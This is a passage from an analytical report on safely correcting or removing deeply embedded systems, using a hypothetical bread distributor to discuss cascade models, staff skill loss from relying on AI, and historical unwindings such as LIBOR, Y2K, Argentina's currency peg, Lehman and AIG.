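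The model also assumes that nobody repairs anything during the cascade. Valdez and colleagues describe a cascade in which repairers work outwards from the edge of the surviving group. They can restore a failed pair only if both partners are next to working systems, and at each stage they succeed with a certain probability. If that probability is above a critical value, the whole system recovers.

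Restarting after a complete collapse may be harder than avoiding one. P = 0 solves the equation for every value of p, including p = 1, so the engineers could put back every forecaster and ordering system and still have nothing running. Each one needs the others to be running first. Valdez and colleagues discuss other recovery models that behave similarly, in which the conditions for restoring a network differ from those that made it collapse. A rollback plan therefore needs some depots that, like some power stations, can start alone, for example from a fixed order list.

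The equation also leaves out time. If an ordering system can run for three days on old forecasts and the engineers finish a batch within that time, there may be no cascade.

### Power grids and banks

All of these models treat failure as a loss of connection. A power grid can also fail because too much current flows through the lines that remain. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared connection-based models with a simulation that recalculates the flow of power after each failure, using 40 areas of the eastern North American grid.

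The average trends were similar, but in individual simulations the loss of connections poorly predicted the size of the blackout. The correlation was 0.477 overall and only 0.210 when the failures were random. Many disturbances that removed less than a tenth of the connections still caused very large blackouts. The size of the blackout also depended heavily on which substations failed. Ten random failures blacked out 20 per cent of the load on average. Ten failures at the substations carrying the most power blacked out 72 per cent, and ten at those carrying the least blacked out 5 per cent.

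The areas had between 336 and 1,473 substations, so ten was at most 3 per cent of them. The table's figure of 38.6 per cent is far too high to be a safe limit for a power grid. The simulation is also simplified, but it includes the mechanism that the connection models leave out.

More dependence can also reduce the risk. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, coupled a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 substations, to a simulated communication network and made 5 per cent of the substations fail. In two of their three versions, the grid withstood the failures better as the coupling increased, because the communication network let a control centre see which lines were overloaded and cut supply or demand before those lines failed. Coupling did harm only in the third version, where a substation failed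 as soon as it lost communication. The researchers call that version extreme and unrealistic.

The original model contains only harmful links, so it can't show any benefit from coupling. The distributor might have both harmful and helpful links. The link between F and O spreads failures if O stops when F stops, but helps to contain them if F sends a warning and O switches to last week's sales. An assessor should therefore check both whether each link exists and what it does during a failure.

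An intermediate amount of coupling sometimes works best. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks (2011)* models load passing between connected networks. In that model, a moderate increase in interconnection cut one network's chance of a large cascade by 70 per cent, because the other network could absorb extra load, but too much interconnection made things worse. Korkali and colleagues found no such intermediate level, so the best amount probably depends on what the links carry.

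The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed in 2015 that dense links between banks make a financial system safer when losses are small, because many lenders each absorb a little. When losses are large enough, the same links spread them and make the whole system more fragile. This is a theoretical result about debts, but it is a reason to be careful with pilot projects. Removing a small batch from a densely linked set of systems may have almost no visible effect, and the engineers may then conclude that removing a batch five times the size would also be fine.

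### Estimating a limit for a particular set of systems

The distributor can account for the power-grid objection by including depot capacity in its estimate. When some depots stop, the others have to take over their customers. Suppose each depot can handle 25 per cent more than its normal load. If the work spreads evenly, the group can lose a fifth of its depots, because the remaining four-fifths would each do a quarter more. But once knock-on failures are included, removing a fifth leaves only 71 per cent working, fewer than the 80 per cent needed. The largest batch that keeps the load within capacity is about 15 per cent, less than half the earlier limit of 38.6 per cent. The limit would be lower still if nearby depots had to take most of the extra work.

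For a real group of companies, nobody needs to assume random links. Engineers who have a dependency map can simulate each batch directly:

1. Record each system's capacity, its waiting time and any fallback, as well as its links.
2. Remove the planned batch from the map.
3. Stop every system that has lost something it needs and has run out of waiting time, and pass its work to the systems that would take it over.
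4. Stop any system that is now overloaded, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. Run the simulation again with some random faults added, and with the previous batch still out.
6. Choose the largest batch that keeps the minimum service running in all of these cases.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the dependency map, and missing links usually make it too optimistic. Engineers should start by removing a smaller batch than the simulation allows and compare the actual knock-on failures with the predicted ones.

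They should also simulate removals that other people could impose on them. If 450 of the 1,000 depots run their forecasters on the same outside model, its supplier can remove 45 per cent of the depots in one day, regardless of the replacement schedule. That exceeds the threshold even under the original equation's optimistic assumptions. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on one of three families of models, so a concentration of this size is plausible. The distributor could reduce the danger by spreading its depots across independent suppliers, or by giving enough depots a fallback that doesn't use the model.

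## Checking whether people can still do the work

A fallback that doesn't use the withdrawn model often depends on people. Applying the rule "order what sold last week" takes no human judgment, but it repeats the flaw, because last week's sales in a poor district were 800 loaves. To order 1,000, someone has to look at the empty shelves and the shops' phone messages and judge what people would have bought. If the forecast, F, and the ordering system, O, have done that job for six years, the company may still employ the clerks who used to do it but have nobody who can do it well.

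Clerks who are out of practice handle fewer orders and need time to regain their speed. The bakeries can wait only one day for O's orders. If the clerks need 15 days of retraining, the bakeries go two weeks without usable orders, even though the company's plan lists a fallback. A company can retrain its clerks before a correction if it chooses the date, but not if a supplier withdraws a model overnight. Going back to an older tool, as Pentagon staff did with Excel in 2026, also works only if people remember how to do the job with it.

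### Whether experienced staff lose skill

The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced detection software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies from before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of those from after.

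The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly.

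*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study's 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial wasn't randomised, but it compared each doctor only with themselves. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after it was taken away, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Afterwards they did about as well as before they had it, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

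Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the loss of skill fades once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using it on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors lost little skill because they never relied on the software, which did not improve their results. They had also used it for only about 100 to 310 procedures each. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without the software did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this "a reassuring signal", but doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons.

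Airline pilots have long used automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, though only two ever practised with all the automation off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and only one completed the exercise without an error.

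The researchers also switched off the cockpit's fault alerts without telling the pilots and made some instruments give wrong readings. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but many didn't check the other instruments. Five pilots didn't check the faulty altimeter against other instruments, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

This experiment tested the effect of automation during a flight. It can't show how much skill the pilots had lost over the years, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. But the results follow the same pattern as an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Those pilots kept their hand skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated.

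The distributor's clerks probably still know how to place an order with a bakery. They are more likely to have lost the ability to judge that 800 loaves is too few. If managers tested only whether the clerks could place orders, the clerks would pass but would still order too few loaves.

### Newcomers who never learn the job

Clerks also retire, and those who joined after O was installed have never placed an order themselves. The strongest experiment on this problem is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which studied nearly a thousand students in mathematics lessons. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, it was a randomised trial in about fifty classes at one Turkish high school, with four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with an ordinary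 chat version of GPT-4. Another used a tutor version that had been given teachers' correct solutions and offered hints instead of answers. A control group had only books and notes.

During practice, the chat group scored 48 per cent higher than the control group and the tutor group 127 per cent higher. In a later exam without any help, the chat group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, while the tutor group did about as well as the control group. Most students in the chat group had just asked for the answer, and the chat's answers were right only 51 per cent of the time. They believed they had learned as much as everyone else.

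These students had never had the skill, so they didn't lose it. The experiment shows that people can fail to learn a task while appearing to do it well, and that the design of the tool can prevent this. For example, a new clerk could be required to propose an order before seeing O's. But the researchers measured only short-term results, in one subject at one school.

Several newer studies have found similar results. In the randomised experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with their first problems solved fewer and skipped more once that help was removed. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. This evidence is weaker because participants chose whether to ask, and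 those who struggled may have asked more often.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews such experiments and concludes that they don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, programmers who had AI help learned less about an unfamiliar code library. In another, by Karny and colleagues, people did better with help and no worse afterwards. Most of these studies test people soon after the help ends, so they provide little evidence about a clerk who has relied on O for six years.

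### A claimed threshold for skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make the most direct claim that dependence on AI has a measurable threshold. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work they delegate to AI. K is the AI's ability as a fraction of an expert's. In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, and they learn faster the more they already know. They forget at a rate β, in proportion to the work they delegate. The number ε, which the researchers set to 0.01, lets people who have lost all their skill start learning again.

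In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond. They also copy their colleagues, whose average delegation is D̄, and δ is how strongly their colleagues influence them.

If K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. The starting point determines which one people reach. If K is 1 or more, only the second is stable.

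Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 time steps for many values of K:

| AI ability, K | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

Skill falls most steeply at a K of about 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. The paper also claims that people who do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI would keep most of their skill.

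### Testing the claim

AI has already crossed the threshold, according to the researchers' table. They estimate K by dividing a model's scores on four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by expert scores. GPT-4 gets 0.86 for March 2023, or 0.83 with a corrected bar exam score, and later models get 0.94 to 0.96. The time steps in the paper's model don't correspond to a fixed number of months, so the lack of a visible collapse since 2023 doesn't refute it. But a threshold that AI passed at least two years ago is no use as a warning that a correction is about to become impossible.

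The 0.85 figure is also where a simulated curve is steepest, but the behavior of the equations changes qualitatively only at K = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier drop to random variation, which pushes some people into dependence, and they say the threshold should be treated as a hypothesis.

The result also depends on the starting point. Everyone in the simulation begins with a skill of about 0.8 and delegates about a tenth of their work. The standard values for γ and δ are equal, so delegation falls whenever people's lead over the AI, H − K, is larger than D. With K at 0.9, the simulated people start behind the AI and delegate more and more. A workforce that starts with a skill of 0.95 and delegates 2 per cent of its work has a lead of 0.05, so its delegation shrinks and its skill grows. Because the same AI can lead to opposite results, the 0.85 figure is specific to the workforce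 in the simulation.

The data are not enough to tell whether there is a sudden drop. Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from studies like those above, but they treated the Turkish students' 17 per cent shortfall as forgetting. They also counted a task that 38 per cent of pilots failed as a 38 per cent loss of skill, though the pilots had no earlier score for comparison. They fitted the model to school mathematics results from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close, but a gradual decline in test scores is not evidence of a sudden drop, and they acknowledge that the fit doesn't prove the internet caused the decline.

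Their own figures contradict the claim about practice. With K at 0.9, doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI leaves an average skill of 0.305, compared with 0.159 without the rule. That is nearly double, but still less than a third of full skill. The average passes one half only at 40 per cent.

Even these figures depend on how fast people learn. If a rule holds delegation at a fixed share D, and ε is small enough to ignore, the first equation settles at

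H = 1 − βD / (α(1 − D))

or close to zero if that is negative. Take the forgetting rate of 0.02 that they estimate for the Polish doctors, and let people do a fifth of the work themselves. If α is 1, the value the researchers assume when they estimate forgetting rates, people keep 92 per cent of their skill. If α is 0.05, as in the simulations, they keep less than 2 per cent. The model therefore can't tell a company how much practice its clerks need until somebody measures how fast they learn.

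Its most alarming prediction concerns recovery. Park and colleagues say that people who had lost all their skill would need about 1/(αε) time steps to recover, which is 100/α, or 2,000 steps when α is 0.05. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice. But this takes the pace of learning at the very beginning, when people know almost nothing, and assumes that it never improves. In the first equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. If nobody delegates, the time from zero to half of full skill is

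t = ln(102) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

which is about 92 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which also contradicts the 2,000. For comparison, people who delegate everything take about 154 steps to fall from full skill to 1 per cent.

In this model, lasting loss comes mainly from people delegating again. At half of full skill they are still far behind an AI with a K of 0.9, and if they are free to choose, they soon hand the work back. They would have to work unaided for about 135 steps to catch up with it. If the AI is as good as the best experts, they never overtake it, and the practice rule has to be permanent. A company might find a permanent rule expensive, and its competitors might not adopt one, but the skill would still be recoverable.

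### How to check a workforce

A company can measure its own staff without settling any of this:

1. List the tasks that people would take over, with the minimum quality and the number of cases a day.
2. Choose staff at random and have them do those tasks without the system, using past weeks for which the company knows the right answer.
3. Include some wrong inputs without telling them, and record who notices.
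4. Count the people who pass and could work at the same time.
5. Retrain some of those who fail, and record how long they take to pass.

The distributor would get the right answers from the overstocked shops, where sales show real demand. Clerks would receive a forecast of 800 loaves and phone messages from shops that had run out, and the company would see who questioned the forecast. Casner and colleagues' simulator study is a good model for this trial. They chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to and told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

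Managers shouldn't judge skills by what staff say about their own, since the Turkish students misjudged theirs, or by the quality of work done with the system running. They also need to test enough cases. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change from 30 to 35 per cent. A trial of 50 orders would reveal only a severe loss of skill.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, argues that the loss of skills people once had is the easiest kind to detect, because they do worse on tests they used to pass. A company needs an earlier result for comparison, so it should run the first trial before it installs the system. If it didn't, it can still check whether staff can provide the minimum service, which is what matters for a fallback.

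Suppose the minimum is 300 orders a day, and the distributor's six clerks each handled 50 before O arrived. In the trial, four of them pass, at 30 orders a day each, so the fallback can cover only 120. If 15 days of retraining brings all six back to 50, the fallback can then meet the minimum. The company can keep O running until then, or keep more clerks in practice to avoid the delay. These figures assume that the six clerks don't also have to cover for the audit system, A.

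Trial results go out of date as people stop practising, and aviation rules allow for this. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who have not flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but after six months they are no longer allowed to fly on instruments, which takes more mental work. A company could likewise count clerks as qualified only if they have judged demand unaided in the past six months, and it could repeat the trials as disconnection drills.

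Retraining time depends on how often the work comes up. In studies that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees' detection improved after about 140 supervised colonoscopies and became adequate after 325 on men and 539 on women. A trainee who performed ten a week on women would need about a year. These figures are for beginners, and people who once had the skill may relearn it faster. But some work is seasonal, and a clerk who had to relearn Christmas ordering in June could practice only on old records.

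Someone also has to teach the work. Park and colleagues interpret a higher ε in their model as better training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 steps to 28. These figures are no more reliable than the rest of the model, but the advice to improve teaching is sensible. If the last clerk who ordered bread by hand retires without writing anything down, the others will have to learn the job from the shops.

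## Comparing with past cases of unwinding

A company that has timed and mapped its systems and tested its clerks can predict how a correction will go, but its measurements may be wrong. It can check the prediction against past attempts at large corrections. Four are well documented: the retirement of the LIBOR interest rate, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the end of Argentina's currency peg, and the failures of September 2008, when the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail and rescued the insurer AIG a day later.

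| Case | What was embedded, and its flaw | What depended on it | How long correction took | Cost | Collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | An interest rate that banks could manipulate | Contracts worth about $400 trillion on paper | About 10 years | Billions of dollars | No |
| Year 2000 | Years stored as two digits | Computers almost everywhere | About 5 years | $100 to $225 billion in the US | No |
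| Argentina | A peso fixed at one dollar when it needed to fall | Dollar debts across the economy | 3 years of delay, then weeks | Output fell by nearly a fifth | Yes |
| Lehman | Long-term assets paid for with short-term loans | More than 900,000 derivatives contracts | Days to fail, years to settle | About $286 billion to creditors, by an early estimate | Yes, in credit markets |
| AIG | Guarantees that the firm couldn't pay | Banks that relied on the guarantees | About 4 years | Up to $182 billion of public support, later recovered | No |

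### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another without security. Each day a panel of banks submitted figures, and their average set the interest on mortgages, company loans, bonds and derivatives. By the 2010s banks rarely borrowed this way, so most submissions were based on judgement. The banks also held contracts whose value depended on the rate. Some tried to rig it, and lenders paid billions of dollars in fines, according to FM magazine's *Britain starts countdown on LIBOR’s ‘final chapter’*.

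The $400 trillion figure comes from the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). The *ARRC Closing Report* (2023) puts the dollar version alone at about $200 trillion, ten times US annual output. The report is by the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, a group made up largely of financial firms that the Federal Reserve convened to find a replacement for LIBOR. Both figures are face values. In most derivatives the two sides exchange only interest on the sum, so the money at stake was much smaller.

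The contracts were the main obstacle. Most covered a gap of a few days in LIBOR's publication, but few had a workable rule for its permanent end. A typical floating-rate bond would have paid the last published rate until it matured. Many business loans would have switched to a much higher rate. The standard derivatives clause required the parties to ask several banks for quotes, but didn't specify what to pay if fewer than two replied. Changing a bond's clause usually required the consent of every holder. In the terms used for the distributor, the waiting time was a few days and the replacement time was years.

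Regulators first tried to alter LIBOR by requiring banks to base their submissions on real loans where there were any. There were too few such loans, and some banks began to leave the panel. So the committee decided to replace LIBOR, and in June 2017 it chose SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans secured by US government bonds. SOFR began publication in April 2018, five years before the last dollar panel closed.

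People needed more than a substitute to switch from LIBOR. According to the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, most firms went on using LIBOR after the authorities had described its weaknesses and warned that it might end. They began to take the warnings seriously in July 2017, when Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK regulator, said publicly that he could not guarantee LIBOR after 2021. Until then, they kept signing LIBOR contracts that someone would later have to change.

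Clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of many derivatives, converted their old contracts in bulk, and most other dollar derivatives moved under an industry protocol, according to FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*. A firm that signed the protocol accepted the new fallback clause in all its old contracts with other signatories, so nobody had to renegotiate them one at a time. New York in 2021 and Congress in 2022 passed laws that supplied a clause for American contracts with no workable one.

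The remaining tool was a temporary "synthetic" LIBOR. The FCA, the UK regulator, used a new legal power to make LIBOR's administrator keep publishing some versions of the rate, calculated by a different method, according to its own summary. New contracts couldn't use them. The regulator ended them in stages, and the last three were last published on 30 September 2024.

The distributor could borrow this idea for the transport manager who copies the forecast, F, into a spreadsheet. Engineers could keep filling the old file from the corrected F and announce when it will stop. But once F is corrected, the ordering system, O, would order too much milk because of its 1.25 multiplier. LIBOR's reformers had the same problem, because lenders had set their margins with LIBOR in mind and the new rates tended to be lower. They added a fixed amount to the new rates, based on the past gap between old and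 new, so that loans didn't suddenly become cheaper.

The Alternative Reference Rates Committee reports that the transition avoided serious disruption, though it took millions of hours. Official bodies and committees are judging their own project, but many other people would have noticed if interest payments had stopped on a large scale. The committee also says that most of this effort would have been unnecessary if the contracts had named a workable replacement from the start. It now advises firms to list substitutes in order, each to be used if the one before it disappears. For O, the list might be F, then last week's sales, then a fixed order for each shop.

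### The year 2000

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. They expected the problem to disappear as companies replaced their machines, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. But the programs stayed in use longer than the machines, and a program that read "00" as 1900 could miscalculate an age, a debt or an expiry date.

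The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), lists several estimates of the cost of repair. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, roughly 1 per cent of a year's national output. One research firm estimated $134 billion and another $150 to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ran from $320 billion to $500 billion. Nobody had agreed on how to count the cost, and one common method was to allow a dollar per line of code. Some of the money went on new equipment that companies would have bought a few years later.

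After the year 2000 date change, people reported hundreds of faults, including late US Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange. Most were quickly corrected, and none caused serious disruption. The full number is unknown because companies had no reason to publicise their faults. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the official international centre, though reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

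The need for the spending is still open to dispute, because countries that started late also had few problems. The committee suggests that late starters could use tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. It adds that some did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, while others relied on manual operation or set their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem. These explanations are plausible, but the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to make repairs, so it was assessing its own advice. Its report also shows that one forecast was far too high. In late 1998, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small computers inside other machines, to fail, but analysis of tests a year later put the figure at 0.001 per cent.

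The case is still useful evidence about corrections, even if the date fault would have done little harm. The repairs changed an enormous amount of software in about five years, and the committee notes that fixing one part of a program often introduces new defects elsewhere. By the premise about disturbance, the repairs should themselves have caused failures. They probably caused many small ones, but no collapse.

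One reason is that many repairs could happen separately. In a method called windowing, engineers left the two-digit dates alone and changed how a program read them, for instance by taking 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s. Other programs could keep sending the same data, so the two sides didn't have to change on the same day. But they still had to agree on where to divide the centuries, and somebody had to maintain that agreement. If one program divided them at 30 and another at 50, the first would read "35" as 1935 and the second as 2035.

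Nobody was in charge of the whole effort. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem says that top-down regulation was impractical outside industries that were already heavily regulated. Congress instead passed laws that limited lawsuits and encouraged companies to share information, and industries checked on one another. Telephone companies, for example, assessed the power companies they relied on. Many organisations found that their inventories of computer systems were wrong or missing, and had to compile them before they could start.

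### Argentina's peg to the dollar

In early 1991, prices in Argentina were rising by 27 per cent a month. That spring the government pegged the currency to the dollar by law and required the central bank, in principle, to hold enough foreign reserves to back the money it issued. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004), the government designed the peg with "credible assurances of nonreversibility". People trusted the peso because the government couldn't easily abandon the peg. By 1993 annual inflation was in single digits, and the economy grew by nearly 6 per cent a year on average from 1991 to 1998.

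The flaw began to matter in the second half of 1998. Export prices fell, the peso rose with the dollar, and early in 1999 Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency. A country in this position would normally let its currency fall to make its exports cheaper. Under the peg, Argentine wages and prices had to fall instead. They fell too slowly, and the country went into a long recession. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also blames weak public finances. It argues that they were incompatible with the peg, and that a government with budget surpluses could have borrowed to get through the bad years.

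By then much of the economy had adapted to the peg. Because a peso was worth a dollar, people and companies with incomes in pesos had borrowed in dollars. Suppose a shopkeeper earned 1,000 pesos a month and owed $10,000, or ten months' income. At the late-2002 exchange rate of 3.4 pesos to the dollar, the same debt would equal 34 months' income. Correcting the exchange rate would ruin borrowers like this unless somebody else took the loss. In 2002 the government converted most domestic dollar loans into pesos one for one, which moved much of the loss to the banks.

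Few politicians wanted to start unwinding the peg. In the 1999 election even the main opposition party promised to keep it. IMF staff began to consider ways to leave the peg that year, but they didn't raise the subject with the Argentine government or the IMF's own board. They feared a leak would set off a run on the currency, and they already judged the cost of leaving to be very high. During 2001 the IMF raised its total commitment to $22 billion, with no plan for what to do if the peg failed anyway. In December the government restricted withdrawals from banks and then defaulted on its debt, and in early January 2002 it gave up the peg. The economy shrank by 11 per cent that year and unemployment passed 20 per cent.

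The IMF Independent Evaluation Office describes a trap that resembles a correction threshold. In good times, politicians have no reason to abandon a currency peg that works. In bad times, if debts are in dollars, leaving costs so much that no politician will accept it. The country therefore leaves only when events force it to, and pays more than if it had left earlier.

But the office also thinks there were better dates, and suggests early 2001, when the country still had ample reserves and the IMF still had large sums to lend. It concedes that the costs would have been very high even then, and that nobody can test what would have happened.

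Uruguay is a rough comparison. In 2002 it let its currency float, received exceptional IMF support, and persuaded creditors to accept new terms without missing a payment. Its economy also contracted sharply but was growing again the next year. Uruguay's economy relied less on dollar debts, and its creditors had just watched Argentina default, so its success doesn't prove that Argentina could have done the same.

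Argentina's output began to grow again in 2003 and passed its 1998 level around 2005. The country had accepted a collapse to end a peg that its designers had tried to make irreversible. The collapse was terrible for the people who lived through it, but it was temporary. To avoid such delays, the office recommends "stop-loss rules", under which the lender decides at the outset what evidence would show that its strategy has failed.

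### Lehman Brothers and AIG

Lehman Brothers funded its long-term assets partly with short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew. It was also a party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. When it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, it had 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries, and the laws of more than 80 jurisdictions applied to its businesses outside the United States.

Lehman made almost no preparations for bankruptcy. According to Fleming and Sarkar, in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, Lehman hired bankruptcy lawyers on 10 September and was still considering taking six months to wind down its positions on 14 September, the day before it filed. Managers had avoided planning partly because they thought preparing for bankruptcy would help bring it about. An examiner later estimated that the abruptness of the filing cost Lehman's estate up to $75 billion, though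 others argue that the losses on derivatives were much smaller.

Bankruptcy normally stops creditors from seizing what they are owed, which gives the failed company time. US law exempts derivatives, so Lehman's counterparties could end their contracts at once. Small counterparties did so within weeks. Contracts with large institutions, a small share by number but a large share by value, took several years to terminate, and settling the claims took longer. Creditors at first expected to recover about 21 per cent of $362 billion in claims, and later payments appear to have exceeded that.

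Some parts of Lehman fared much better. The US brokerage didn't file on 15 September. Loans from the Federal Reserve kept it running for a week while the British bank Barclays bought it, and customers' accounts moved to Barclays fairly smoothly. People who had traded with Lehman through clearing houses also got most of their money back, whereas many who dealt with it directly lost heavily. Fleming and Sarkar worked for the New York branch of the Federal Reserve, so they had some interest in showing that its lending helped, but the contrast is clear. On the day Lehman filed, the brokerage had a prospective buyer and enough money to last until the sale, and the rest of the firm had neither.

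Credit markets seized up within days of Lehman's failure. The failure wasn't the only cause, since many lenders held the same kinds of mortgage assets and would have taken losses anyway. The episode still fits models of financial contagion in which dense links absorb small losses but spread large ones.

AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, had sold banks guarantees against losses on mortgage securities. As the securities lost value, the contracts required AIG to hand over cash that it didn't have. If it had failed, banks across the United States and Europe would have lost their protection on the same day. The Federal Reserve lent AIG up to $85 billion on 16 September, and public support eventually peaked at about $182 billion. This gave AIG time to shrink a derivatives portfolio of well over $1 trillion. The government sold its last shares in December 2012 and reported a profit of about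 $22.7 billion.

The rescue paid AIG's counterparties in full, including banks that had relied on AIG's guarantees without checking whether it could pay. That is a drawback too, since it encourages people to build the same kind of dependence again. The government's profit depended on luck as well as judgement, because nobody in 2008 knew how far the assets would fall.

### What has changed since 2008

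The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis, requires the largest US banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, explaining how they could fail without a public rescue. Each plan must list the bank's important operations, the links between its subsidiaries and the services each one needs, so part of the plan is a dependency map. Regulators can reject a plan that isn't credible.

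The act also created an Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets a government agency, the FDIC, take control of a large failing financial company. The FDIC already had authority over nearly every aspect of a failed bank's affairs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* describes, but companies like Lehman went through the bankruptcy courts. Later rules made many counterparties of the largest banks wait a day or two before ending their derivatives contracts, so that a failing bank can pass to a new owner with its contracts intact.

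Governments have also moved most standard derivatives into clearing houses. A clearing house collects collateral from both sides and records every position it holds, so it has the list of dependants that Lehman's counterparties lacked. But many firms now rely on a few clearing houses, much as the distributor's six systems might all rely on one outside model. If a clearing house failed, the problem would be worse than before.

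One change has the opposite effect. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2014), notes that Dodd-Frank limited the Federal Reserve's power to make emergency loans like those of 2008. Such loans kept the brokerage running until its sale.

The plans have had few real tests. Credit Suisse had one, but when the bank came close to failure in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency takeover by its rival UBS instead. The plan might have worked, but the decision suggests that officials facing a collapse over a weekend may not trust a procedure that nobody has used at full scale.

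### The conditions that separate the outcomes

Four conditions seem relevant: an available substitute, an authority that can bind everyone, time, and a known list of dependants.

| Case | Substitute | Authority over everyone | Time | List of dependants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | SOFR and similar rates | Regulators and legislatures | 10 years | Compiled along the way |
| Year 2000 | Repaired programs | None | 5 years | Compiled along the way |
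| Argentina | A floating peso, which broke the promise behind dollar debts | Over domestic contracts only | 3 years, unused | Roughly known |
| Lehman | A buyer for part of the firm | None | Less than a week | Largely unknown to outsiders |
| AIG | None, so the government kept it running | The government, as lender and main owner | 4 years, bought with public money | Known to AIG |

The time available matches the outcomes best. In all three cases without a collapse, people had years to act and used them. With enough time, they could also make up for other gaps. Neither LIBOR's reformers nor the engineers of the 1990s had a full list of dependants when they started, and SOFR didn't exist when the search for a replacement began.

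Authority fits these cases less well, since no one was in charge of the year 2000 repairs. The calendar set a deadline that no one could postpone, so no authority had to set one. LIBOR had no such deadline, and many firms waited until a regulator gave them one. An authority may therefore matter most where someone has to choose the deadline, or where a few people can block a change, as individual bondholders could.

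Argentina had three years and didn't use them, and Lehman's managers refused to plan, in both cases partly for fear that news of a plan would cause the collapse. If people hear that a peg may end, each does best to change pesos into dollars before the others do, and every exchange brings the end closer. The same holds for a bank's lenders. People could not profit in this way from learning that LIBOR would end in 2021 or that the year 2000 was coming, so their best response was to prepare. An assessor should therefore add a fifth question to the four conditions, about what dependants will do when they hear of the correction.

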